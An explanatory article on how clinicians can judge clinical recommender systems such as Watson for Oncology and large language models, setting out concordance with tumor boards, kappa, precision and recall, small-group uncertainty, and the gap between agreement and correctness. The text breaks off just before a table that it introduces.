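# Relying on clinical recommender systems case by case: uneven agreement with specialists and the detection of unreliable output

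## What a clinical recommender does and why its errors are hard to see

A clinical recommender is software that proposes a specific treatment, test, drug or triage level for an individual patient. A clinician then decides what to do with the proposal. These programs work in quite different ways, but in all of them a wrong proposal usually looks just like a right one on the screen, so the clinician has to decide for each patient how far to rely on it.

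*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Scientific American, 2017), an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, describes one such decision at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida. Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, recommended a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. The oncologists had already chosen the same regimen. One of them, Sujal Shah, called the suggestion fine and later said that the journal articles displayed with it had made him more confident in the regimen.

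Shah had a regimen from Watson and articles to support it, but the articles justified the choice less than they seemed to. Watson's proposals came from training by physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and the system searched the literature separately for articles to set beside them. The articles could therefore support the regimen without explaining why Watson had ranked it first. It would have helped Shah most to know how often Watson's first choice had been right for earlier patients of about this age, with this cancer at this stage, but nobody had published that figure. The research on Watson then consisted of conference abstracts, most of which counted how often it agreed with doctors.

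The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support software, reissued in January 2026, recommends that developers describe their validation studies well enough for a clinician to judge the software's limits, such as "sub-populations with untested or highly variable algorithm performance". Developers may use a different approach, and even those who follow the recommendation may put this information in the labeling rather than on the screen where the clinician reads the proposal.

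### Three kinds of system

After someone enters a patient's details, Watson for Oncology sorts the possible treatments into three lists: "recommended" in green, "for consideration" in orange, and "not recommended" in red. In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) write that green marks a treatment with clear evidence behind it. But at a training session that STAT attended, three Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists were asked to rank the options for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of them, Marisa Kollmeier, objected that without evidence you cannot know whether an option belongs in green, though the group still had to rank them. A doctor who later sees a treatment listed in green cannot tell from the color whether it is there because of a trial or a preference. The training also did not use patient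 outcomes, so the system could not learn that a favored treatment was working badly.

A machine-learning predictor instead uses a model fitted to the records of past patients to estimate something about the new one, such as the chance of sepsis or of a good response to a drug. A rule then turns the estimate into a suggestion of a dose, a drug or a disposition (whether the patient goes home, to a ward or to intensive care). Someone has to choose the rule's threshold, for example whether a 12% risk is high enough to recommend admission, and that choice can be wrong even when the estimate is good.

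Large language models are the newest kind of clinical recommender. The clinician enters a case summary, and the model generates an answer in prose, often with citations. It can respond to almost any case, including kinds nobody has tested it on. Its only information about the patient comes from the summary, so if the clinician leaves out a kidney problem, the answer may be sensible for a patient without one.

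The three kinds do not have the same standing in 2026. IBM sold the data assets of its Watson Health division to an investment firm, which turned them into a company called Merative in 2022. *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data assets*, in Becker's Hospital Review, does not include Watson for Oncology in its list of product lines. The system now matters mainly as a source of evidence, because hospitals in several countries compared its recommendations with those of their own specialists case by case.

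Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a language-model platform that answers clinicians' questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries, though some of these were surely requests for general background, where the answer is a reference rather than a recommendation. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* (2026) notes that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, though the company did not fund the study. TechTarget also reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. Clinicians thus often ask about topics outside their own field, where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer.

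Broader surveys can count uses of AI other than clinical recommendation. More than 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* use AI professionally, but mostly for documentation and summaries. Nearly 40% use it to summarize research and standards of care, which is closer to a recommendation but not quite the same.

The FDA's examples give an idea of the range of predictors, but not of how many hospitals use them. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that software for raising sepsis alarms counts as a medical device, partly because the clinician has no time to review the basis for an alarm. For software that suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, the agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option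 is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A hospital that buys such a program may therefore have to establish the program's track record itself.

The technology has changed more than what the clinician sees. OpenEvidence (2026) announced in July that each of its answers now carries a grade for the quality of the published evidence it cites. The company says the grade applies to the evidence, not to the answer. An answer can cite excellent trials and still apply them to the wrong patient, much as Watson could list good articles beside any regimen it marked in green.

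### Agreement, correctness and types of case

Most of what researchers know about Watson is its concordance, the share of cases in which its output matches the specialists' decision. The specialists are usually a tumor board, a group of doctors from several disciplines that decides on treatment for cancer patients. Zhou and colleagues count a case as concordant when the board's choice appears on Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" list, and also report a stricter count that includes only "recommended" treatments. The choice of rule matters because the looser count includes cases in which Watson ranked the board's choice as an alternative.

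Concordance measures agreement, and the recommender and the specialists can agree on a mistake. Judging whether a recommendation is right requires a reference standard to score it against, such as a board decision, a guideline, a blinded panel or a patient outcome. The same recommendation can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Watson reproduced the preferences of one New York hospital, and doctors abroad complained that its advice favored American patients and methods of care. When one of these doctors disagrees with Watson, the disagreement alone does not show which is mistaken. The patient's outcome does not settle it either, because the patient receives only one of the two treatments and nobody observes how the other would have gone.

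A single overall figure can also mislead. Suppose a recommender is right for 90 of 100 patients with early disease and for 10 of 20 with advanced disease. Its overall accuracy is 100 out of 120, or 83%, which understates its accuracy for the first group and greatly overstates it for the second. The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each case type, a group of patients defined by features known before the decision, such as disease, stage, age or prior treatment. The features must be known beforehand so that the clinician can place a new patient in a group. "Patients who later relapsed" can't be used as a case type, even if it separates good advice from bad. Zhou and colleagues found that Watson's agreement with tumor boards depended on the cancer and its stage.

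### Accepting and rejecting

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the clinician accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible results. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment from outside medicine, uses names for these results that also suit clinical recommendations well.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
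| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Both are behaviors. Trust is an attitude, as Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and it may not match what clinicians do. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) found that participants in a small, mostly nurse sample trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

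The acceptance rate alone is not enough to judge reliance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images and then saw the software's diagnosis. A diagnosis is not yet an action, but the table works in the same way. The two diagnoses differed in 499 assessments. Clinicians switched to the software's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of those final diagnoses were right. The other 16 were cases of over-reliance. Clinicians rejected the software's answer in the remaining 104 assessments and ended up right in 33. The other 71 are harder to classify because the clinician may have rejected a right answer, or rejected a wrong one and given a different wrong answer.

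By contrast, the 223 dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested rarely changed their answers when advice contradicted them. Each classified 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice. When they were initially wrong and the advice was right, they took it in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were initially right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569. The second figure is little evidence of good judgment, because they rejected most of the good advice too. They gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57 in roughly 5,350 classifications. This is about one percentage point, which matches the small improvement the study reports.

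Over-reliance is hard to measure because a clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have reached it unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested this by generating suggestions in every consultation and hiding them in some. Physicians gave a diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was shown and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and the number of matches with hidden suggestions suggests that a simple count of matching errors would overstate over-reliance considerably. Wrong advice does seem to cause harm, though. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), it lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies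 that examined it.

Clinicians can also be misled when the software gives no prompt, and the FDA's guidance counts a resulting failure to act as an error of omission. The table has no cell for this error because there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Which way a recommendation errs

Wrong recommendations can be more or less intensive than they should be. Watson made one that was too intensive when it proposed chemotherapy together with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal hemorrhage, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. DOTmed reports the case from STAT's account of internal IBM documents, and adds that Memorial Sloan Kettering believed it was part of system testing and involved no real patient. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarizes the same documents as showing that IBM's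 own specialists and its customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while IBM was promoting the product to hospitals.

A recommendation can also err in the other direction, by not being intensive enough. For example, a program that assigns patients with chronic back pain to either conservative management or a spine surgeon may send someone who needs the surgeon home with exercises. Other errors have no direction, because the options do not lie on a scale. A program that picks an antibiotic may choose one drug when another, no stronger or weaker, would have suited the infection better.

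A clinician can correct for errors that run in a known direction. If a triage program errs only by placing patients too high, a clinician who doubts its output can consider the level below. If it errs both ways, moving doubtful cases down a level helps patients placed too high but harms those placed too low, and the clinician can't tell from the output which are which. The antibiotic recommendation has no lower level to move to. Even when the direction seems known, it may hold only for some patients. A program that recommends too much treatment for older patients and too little for younger ones can look balanced on average.

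Relying on a recommender sensibly therefore starts with measuring its concordance with specialists for each case type, preferably with Cohen's kappa as well as the raw percentage. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Where the recommender and specialists differ, someone must then adjudicate, or find out which side was right. A clinician has grounds for giving a single recommendation more or less weight only after these steps.

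The next step is to flag doubtful output. One signal is the system's stated confidence, which helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Another is stability, or how consistently the system gives the same recommendation when someone enters the same case again. If a signal falls below a set threshold, the system can withhold its recommendation (abstention). The clinician then checks by hand and acts, sometimes without knowing which way the recommendation is likely to err.

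The last step is to audit the system while it is in use, because its record goes out of date. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told STAT that treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within one week, after a single conference presentation. He said Watson could not be updated that quickly.

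## Measuring agreement separately for each kind of case

Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies, published between 2017 and 2019, that compared Watson for Oncology with tumor boards. Across 2,463 patients, they found an overall concordance of 81.52%. That figure combines results for breast cancer in India with results for stomach cancer in South Korea.

The table splits the cases by cancer and stage, and uses the looser count of concordance, which includes Watson's "for consideration" list. Stage IV cancers have spread to distant organs, unlike those in stages I to III.

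| Cancer | Concordant, stages I–III | Concordant, stage IV | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 657 of 725 (90.6%) | 135 of 165 (81.8%) | 2.29 (1.37 to 3.82) | 0.001 |
| Colon | 75 of 87 (86.2%) | 69 of 94 (73.4%) | 2.31 (1.06 to 5.05) | 0.04 |
| Rectal | 100 of 106 (94.3%) | 33 of 42 (78.6%) | 3.31 (0.60 to 18.25) | 0.17 |
| Gastric | 44 of 64 (68.8%) | 18 of 43 (41.9%) | 9.81 (0.86 to 111.5) | 0.07 |
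| Lung | 92 of 146 (63.0%) | 207 of 228 (90.8%) | 0.32 (0.09 to 1.13) | 0.08 |
| All cancers | 1,026 of 1,193 (86.0%) | 496 of 614 (80.8%) | 1.68 (0.76 to 3.74) | 0.20 |

The odds of agreement are the number of agreements divided by the number of disagreements, and the odds ratio divides the odds in stages I to III by the odds in stage IV. A ratio of 1 means stage makes no difference. For breast and colon cancer the whole interval lies above 1, so Watson and the boards agreed more often about earlier disease. For rectal, gastric and lung cancer the interval includes 1. Zhou and colleagues call the gastric difference significant at P = 0.07 and report P < 0.05 for the lung reversal in their abstract, but neither difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

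The difference between 63.0% and 90.8%, in 374 patients, is not significant because the odds ratio is calculated differently from the percentages. The percentages pool the patients from three lung studies. The odds ratio compares early and late disease within each study and then averages the results, which differed considerably between studies. Pooling can mislead when the studies differ in their mix of patients. If one hospital agrees with Watson more often than the others do and also sees mostly late-stage patients, the pooled percentages will show higher agreement for late-stage disease even if stage has no effect at any hospital. Zhou and colleagues suspect a similar problem, because one of the lung studies had unusually few early-stage patients.

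The stage counts add up to 1,522 agreements in 1,807 cases, or 84.2%, but the reported overall figure is 81.52%. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What counts as agreement

Seven of the nine studies, covering 1,738 cases, recorded which of Watson's lists included the board's choice. The choice was on the "recommended" list in 55.2% of cases and on the "for consideration" list in another 28.9%. Concordance is therefore 55.2% or 84.1%, depending on whether an option on the "for consideration" list counts as a match.

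The looser rule raises agreement much more for some cancers than for others. Agreement rises from 81.8% under the strict rule to 89.9% under the loose one for rectal cancer, and from 36.4% to 79.9% for lung cancer. For most lung patients, Watson's first list did not contain what the board chose, but anyone who saw only the loose figures would think that it handled the two cancers almost equally well. Under the strict rule, the difference between stages also becomes significant for gastric cancer (odds ratio 3.48, interval 1.28 to 9.43) and is no longer significant for breast cancer.

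The agreement rate also depends on how a study counts cases the system cannot handle. In 110 of the 1,738 cases, Watson did not support the case or the board's treatment, and the 84.1% agreement rate counts these as disagreements. Excluding them would raise the rate to 89.8%. One Chinese lung study began with 182 patients, excluded 33 whom Watson did not support, and reported 65.8% concordance among the remaining 149. Counting the 33 as disagreements would lower the rate to 54%. A clinician who may meet such patients needs the rate that includes them, or at least the number excluded.

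Agreement also depends on how specifically the treatment is described. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared the recommendations of small language models, run on local computers, with a board's decisions for 17 patients. One model agreed with the board on whether to aim for cure or palliation in 16 cases, but its first-choice treatment matched the board's in only 6. The first figure is of little use to someone who has to prescribe the treatment.

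The rule for counting a match should depend on how clinicians will use the list. If they will act on the first option they see, only a match with that option should count. If they will read the whole list and choose from it, it is fair to count a match anywhere on the list, though a long enough list will include almost any option a specialist might choose.

### Why the boards differed from Watson

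All nine studies came from India, China or South Korea, not from the country where Watson was trained. One Indian study covered 638 patients with breast cancer, and the other, a conference abstract, covered 362 with colon, rectal or lung cancer. The four Chinese studies covered 362 patients with seven kinds of cancer, 149 with lung cancer, 132 with breast cancer and 30 with colon cancer. The three South Korean studies covered 656 patients with colon cancer, 69 with colorectal cancer and 65 with advanced gastric cancer.

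Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to Watson's American guidelines and training. Surgeons in China and the United States operate on gastric cancer differently and follow different guidelines for treatment afterwards, which would explain why agreement was so low for gastric cancer. The two countries treat colon cancer more similarly, and Watson's advice there was closer to that of the Chinese specialists. For lung cancer, Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, while Chinese hospitals often gave one after the other because they judged that their patients tolerated the combination poorly.

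Certain breast and colon cancer drugs that Watson recommended were also not on the Chinese market. Korean insurance did not cover regorafenib, so some patients with advanced rectal cancer got an older chemotherapy even where Watson and the board both recommended regorafenib. Conversely, Chinese oncologists used two lung cancer drugs, icotinib and Endostar, that were missing from Watson's lists. The Chinese lung study estimated that adding them would raise concordance from 65.8% to 93.2%. The hospital made that estimate after seeing the disagreements, so it is probably too high, but it suggests that most of the disagreements were about which drugs a country uses.

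A few disagreements had nothing to do with the country. Watson ruled out a standard regimen for one colon cancer patient because of a poor kidney test result. The board thought this was temporary, repeated the test a week later, and gave the regimen. Another patient had active tuberculosis along with lung cancer, and the chemoradiotherapy Watson recommended could have let the infection spread. Clinicians at any hospital can look for cases like these.

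Local practice remained a difficulty after Watson. A hospital's concordance figure depends on its guidelines, drugs and insurance as well as on the recommender, so each hospital has to measure its own.

### Language models against tumor boards

For language models, the pooled figures are even less informative. *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025), a review, reports that agreement commonly ranges from 70% to 90%. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (Prabhakaran, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 publications with 3,513 cases and found agreement from 16% to 100%. The highest rates were for prostate cancer, where researchers had told the model to apply international guidelines. A third of the publications had a high level of bias. Another review, *Applications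 of large language models in tumor boards*, covers 31 studies and 3,845 cases, enough that a hospital could find a comparison to support almost any expectation.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google models on 300 cases from a hospital in Ankara. Gemini 2.5, a general model, received the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal cancer guidelines with each case, while MedGemma 27B, which has medical training, received only the case. The table shows how often each model named the same category of treatment as the tumor board, with MedGemma set to its least random mode.

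| Board's decision | Cases | Gemini 2.5 matched | MedGemma matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy before or after surgery | 126 | 108 (86%) | 117 (93%) |
| Active surveillance | 84 | 75 (89%) | 33 (39%) |
| Chemoradiotherapy before or after surgery | 33 | 25 (76%) | 23 (70%) |
| Palliative chemotherapy | 28 | 26 (93%) | 20 (71%) |
| Further tests | 20 | 18 (90%) | 17 (85%) |
| Surgery or another procedure | 9 | 3 (33%) | 1 (11%) |
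| All | 300 | 255 (85%) | 211 (70%) |

Gemini's 85% hides the nine patients for whom the board wanted surgery or another procedure. Gemini matched three and proposed palliative chemotherapy for the other six, which could cost a patient the chance of a cure. MedGemma did badly there too, but most of its disagreements were elsewhere. It proposed chemotherapy for 49 of the 84 patients whom the board only wanted to watch. A hospital that had studied Gemini's weak spots and then installed MedGemma would have been looking in the wrong place. (The comparison says little about general against medical models, since only one of them had the guidelines.)

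Gemini's recommendations for recurrent disease were also often discordant. Two senior board members rated each recommendation as fully concordant, partially concordant or discordant. The published percentages show how each rating was distributed across patient groups, so the 25% reported for recurrent disease is its share of all Gemini's discordant recommendations. Converting the percentages back to counts gives the rate within each group. Recommendations were discordant for 8 of the 17 patients with recurrent disease (47%), compared with 24 of the other 283 (8%), and for 10 of the 52 patients with stage IV disease (19%), compared with 9% of those with earlier stages.

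Newer models still agree with specialists more often on some kinds of case than on others. Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 patients with bile duct cancer and 50 with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. GPT-5.4 matched the board in 80% of the bile duct cases and 66% of the hepatocellular cases. Claude's agreement was lower, at 56% and 38%, largely because it often recommended more tests. It did so 22 times in the bile duct group, compared with 3 times for the board. Among the bile duct cases, both models matched only a third of the board's decisions to give drug treatment before surgery, and GPT-5.4 mostly proposed palliative treatment instead.

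*Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* reports the highest overall agreement of these studies. GPT-5.5 agreed with a breast cancer board on 625 of 688 decisions, or 90.8%. Agreement was 100% for endocrine therapy, radiotherapy and targeted therapy, 83.7% for chemotherapy before surgery, and 80.2% for breast reconstruction. The 90.8% is of little use to a clinician who wants a whole treatment plan, because it counts single decisions, eight for each of 86 patients. The 63 disagreements could have involved as many as 63 patients, and they involved at least 17, because 17 of them were about reconstruction. GPT-5.5 therefore matched the board's whole plan for somewhere between 23 and 69 of the 86 patients.

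*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) included 151 newly diagnosed patients. Oncologists graded how well each model's advice agreed with the board's on a scale of 1 to 4, so the study has no concordance percentage to compare with the others. Low grades (1 or 2) made up about 6% of the grades for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 Thinking and about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap between models seemed widest for patients who might need drug treatment, though Babic and colleagues offer this only as a description because several groups were small. The board chose surgery alone for 102 of the 151 patients, and 69 patients had only one realistic option, which left little room for disagreement.

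Agreement with specialists was poor on treatment before surgery in the bile duct and breast studies. *Pancreatic Tumour Boards and AI Decision Limits*, a trade-press summary of a further study, lists the same weakness, along with tumors that surround blood vessels and scans that may or may not show spread. In these cases, someone must judge whether an operation will become possible. Agreement on surgery itself was less consistent. GPT-5.4 matched 24 of the board's 28 decisions to operate on bile duct cancer, while Gemini matched 3 of 9 in colorectal cancer. This may be partly because surgery was the usual decision in the bile duct cases and a rare one in the colorectal cases, although Gemini did well on other rare decisions, such as further tests.

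### Comparing with the commonest answer

When a board makes the same decision for most of its patients, a recommender can score well without distinguishing between them. The simplest check is to compare its score with that of a rule that always gives the most common decision.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with a board's decisions on 107 cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic disease. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 cases (72.0%). The models' first answers matched the board in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases. Recommending chemotherapy every time would therefore have matched the board in only one fewer case than the best model, and in far more cases than the worst.

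Each case type needs its own baseline, because the baseline can vary as much as the concordance does. In the same series, the board chose chemotherapy for 64 of 77 patients with newly diagnosed disease (83%), but for 13 of 30 whose cancer had recurred or who were already on treatment (43%). A concordance of 70% would be poor for the first group and quite good for the second.

Comparing agreement with the baseline can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 agreed with the board more often in bile duct cancer (80%) than in liver cancer (66%), but it beat the baseline by 24 percentage points in bile duct cancer and by 46 in liver cancer. The board chose surgery for 28 of the 50 bile duct patients, so always answering "surgery" would have scored 56%. In liver cancer, the most common treatment accounted for only 10 of the 50 decisions, so the baseline was 20%. The 80% still matters to the clinician because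 it is the better estimate of how often the advice will match the board. The margin over the baseline measures how much the recommender improves on always giving the most common answer.

When every question has its own options, there is no single most common answer to compare against. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) had four models answer 81 questions from a breast cancer consensus conference. They compared the models' rate of agreement to the rate expected by chance, given the number of options the questions had.

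### Kappa and scores for each treatment

Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction. It asks how often two parties would agree if each kept its own mix of decisions but handed them out to patients at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The colorectal board chose chemotherapy before or after surgery for 42.0% of patients and Gemini chose it for 41.3%, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.420 × 0.413, or 17.4%, of patients. Adding the corresponding products for the other five categories gives a chance agreement of 28.0%. Kappa is then (0.850 − 0.280) / (1 − 0.280) = 0.79, the value that Farzaliyeva and colleagues report.

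Similar percentages of agreement can produce different kappas. Babic and colleagues cite a study of stage II colon cancer in which ChatGPT-5 agreed with a board in 91.1% of decisions between chemotherapy and observation, with a kappa of 0.72. In the breast study, GPT-5.5 agreed on surgery to the armpit lymph nodes in 93.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.86. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement in the colon study and about 50% in the breast study.

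A rule that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, however often it is right, so kappa makes such a rule easy to spot. But a recommender that varies its answers can have a kappa above 0 without beating the baseline. In bile duct cancer, Claude scored 56%, the same as "always surgery" would have, yet its kappa was 0.43. Claude did distinguish between patients. It asked for tests in all three cases where the board wanted them, but lost as many matches by asking for tests in other cases. Someone choosing a recommender should look at both kappa and the baseline.

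A clinician can't tell from either number which recommendations to doubt. That requires scores for each treatment, which can be calculated in two ways. Recall is the share of the board's decisions to use a treatment that the recommender matched. Precision is the share of the recommender's proposals of that treatment that the board had also chosen. Palzer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched all six of the board's decisions to treat liver cancer locally, for example by destroying the tumor with heat, so its recall was 100%. But it proposed local treatment 17 times, so its precision was 6 out of 17, or 35%.

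Studies mostly publish recall, as in the colorectal table above. The clinician usually needs precision, because when "local treatment" appears on the screen, the clinician knows what the recommender has proposed but not yet what the board would decide. A hospital can calculate both scores from a full table of its boards' decisions against the recommendations.

The F1 score, which many studies report, is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either one is low. In the series of Jo and colleagues, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery and from 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy. A system that always answered "chemotherapy" would also have scored 0.84 for chemotherapy, but 0 for surgery. A good F1 score for the most common treatment is therefore weak evidence of agreement, and the scores for less common treatments are worth checking first.

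### Small groups

Splitting cases into types leaves few cases in each. For instance, *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) included 30 patients across three kinds of cancer. If a recommender agrees with the tumour board in 5 of 10 cases of some type, the observed rate is 50%, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from 24% to 76%. The true agreement rate for that type could be very poor or close to the rate for the other types.

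Gemini matched the specialists in 3 of 9 surgical cases, with a confidence interval from 12% to 65%. The interval is wide but lies entirely below the overall agreement of 85%. Recommendations were discordant for 8 of 17 recurrent patients, with an interval from 26% to 69%, and even 26% is about three times the rate in the other patients. Reports should print the interval beside the figure for each case type, because readers will otherwise compare a figure from 9 patients with one from 126 as if they were equally reliable.

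An interval shows the uncertainty but does not say which single number to use. A small group's own rate is too jumpy, and the overall rate ignores what the group has shown. Shrinkage is a compromise between them. It starts from an assumed rate, called the prior mean, treats this as if it came from a certain number of earlier cases, and adds the real cases:

estimate = (matches + prior mean × prior cases) / (cases + prior cases)

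Suppose the recommender agrees with the board in 80% of all cases, and we use that rate as a prior with the weight of 10 cases, which adds 8 imaginary matches. If a group has 5 real matches in 10 real cases, its estimated agreement is (5 + 8) / (10 + 10), or 65%, with an interval of about 43% to 84%. The prior has less effect as real cases accumulate, so with 50 matches in 100 cases the estimate would be 58 / 110, or 53%.

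How many cases the prior should count for depends on how much agreement is likely to differ between case types. If agreement in earlier data was between 75% and 85% for every type, the overall rate is a good guide to a new type and could count for 50 cases or more. If agreement ranged from 40% to 95%, as it did with Watson, the overall rate should count for only a few cases. Statistical software can estimate this number from the spread between types.

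The prior mean needs as much care. Shrinking Gemini's surgical cases towards its overall 85%, with the prior again worth 10 cases, would raise the estimate from 33% to 61%. I would not trust that figure, because there was already reason to think that surgery differs from the rest: MedGemma failed on the same cases, and six of the nine patients got the same unwelcome proposal. It is better to shrink towards the rate for similar cases elsewhere, if someone has measured it, than towards the overall rate for a set of cases that the group does not resemble.

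### Choosing case types in advance

Small groups are most misleading when someone searches them for poor agreement. If a recommender agrees with the board 80% of the time for every kind of patient, and 200 cases are divided into 20 types of 10, each type has about a 3% chance of showing 5 matches or fewer. There is about a 49% chance that at least one type will show agreement of 50% or worse, even though the recommender has no real weakness there. Clinicians would then distrust good advice for those patients, and might be less careful with others who need more care.

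The group with the lowest agreement rate in a search also looks worse than it is, even when the weakness is real, because its low rate is partly due to chance. The rate will probably rise as more cases arrive, and someone who has changed the software in the meantime may mistakenly attribute the rise to that change.

The remedy is to write down the case types before looking at any agreement figures, with a reason to expect agreement to differ for each type. The evidence so far suggests separating cases by stage, frailty, whether the disease is newly diagnosed or recurrent, and whether surgeons consider the tumor operable. A hospital might add patients who need a drug that its insurers do not cover. The list should be short enough that each type includes a usable number of cases, and it should define what counts as a match.

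Jo and colleagues did much of this when they looked for features associated with the 17 cases in which all four models disagreed with the board. Because there were so few cases, they tested only three features, chosen on clinical grounds. Recurrent or on-treatment disease raised the odds of complete disagreement about fivefold (interval 1.65 to 17.68), and a tumor in the pancreas raised them about sevenfold (2.03 to 26.78). A clinician can use both of these features. The third, low agreement within the board itself, raised the odds about tenfold (1.54 to 69.38), but it is known only after the board has met.

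Farzaliyeva and colleagues instead compared agreement across nine patient and treatment variables for Gemini and for MedGemma at two settings, and they call the results exploratory. With 27 tests, one or two would fall below P = 0.05 by chance. The difference for Gemini between recurrent and other disease (P < 0.001) would remain significant after correction for all 27 tests, but the difference between stages (P = 0.033) would not, even if the correction covered only the nine variables.

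An unexpected weakness is still worth recording, and a dangerous one may justify extra caution immediately. To test whether the weakness is real, the hospital should add that type of case to its list and count agreement again in new patients, excluding the cases where it first noticed the problem.

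## Finding out which side was right when recommender and specialists differ

A hospital can count agreement for each case type to find where its recommender and specialists differ, but the counts don't establish which side was right. In 2017, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson for Oncology on 31 virtual patients. About a third of its proposals matched Danish practice, about a third were somewhat similar, and the rest were completely different. One of the doctors called the advice seriously flawed in a third of the cases.

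The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the doctor was right. Besides following American guidelines, Watson gave particular weight to American trials. The Danish oncologists considered many of those trials biased and put more trust in Nordic studies, which can draw on cancer registries that cover whole populations. The two sides' recommendations therefore rested on different judgments about which trials to trust. The number of matches would be the same whether the Danes had judged the trials correctly, in which case Watson was giving bad advice, or the Americans had, in which case some Danish patients could have had a better treatment.

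### Why agreement is not correctness

IBM advertised Watson using concordance figures from hospitals in several countries. Such figures rise with every agreement between Watson and the specialists, whether or not the treatment they agreed on was good.

If the software and the doctors have both chosen the best treatment available, the software has only confirmed what the doctors would have done anyway. If both have made the same mistake, high concordance falsely reassures the doctors and encourages the developers to leave the mistake uncorrected.

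When a recommender and the specialists disagree, the recommender may have found a better treatment that the specialists missed. Hospitals buy recommenders partly in the hope of such cases, but each one counts against the recommender in a concordance study.

*Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which Watson's concordance was 0.68 with junior physicians, 0.49 with mid-level physicians and 0.54 with senior ones. These figures don't show who was correct. Watson could have agreed most with the juniors because they were the better doctors or because it made the mistakes a junior would make.

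### How far a tumor board can serve as the standard

One could reasonably reply that agreement with a tumor board ought to count as some evidence that a recommendation is right, because the board's decision is often the best standard a hospital has. Board members have seen the scans and often know the patient. Survival takes years to measure, and guidelines leave many cases open.

How much it counts for depends on how often the board is right. Suppose there are two options for each patient and exactly one is right. Let c be the concordance, e the share of cases in which the specialists are right, and a the share in which both sides are right. The specialists alone are then right in e − a of the cases. In every other disagreement the recommender alone is right, which gives (1 − c) − (e − a). Adding the cases in which both are right gives

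recommender's accuracy = 1 − c − e + 2a

The study measures c, and we assume a value for e, but a is unknown. It can't be larger than c or e, and it can't be smaller than c + e − 1, because two groups of cases that add up to more than 100% must overlap by at least the excess. Putting these limits into the formula shows that when c + e is at least 1, the recommender's accuracy lies between c + e − 1 and 1 − |c − e|.

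If the recommender agrees with specialists in 80% of cases and the specialists are right in 90%, the recommender's accuracy must lie between 70% and 90%. The table shows how these limits are calculated for 100 patients.

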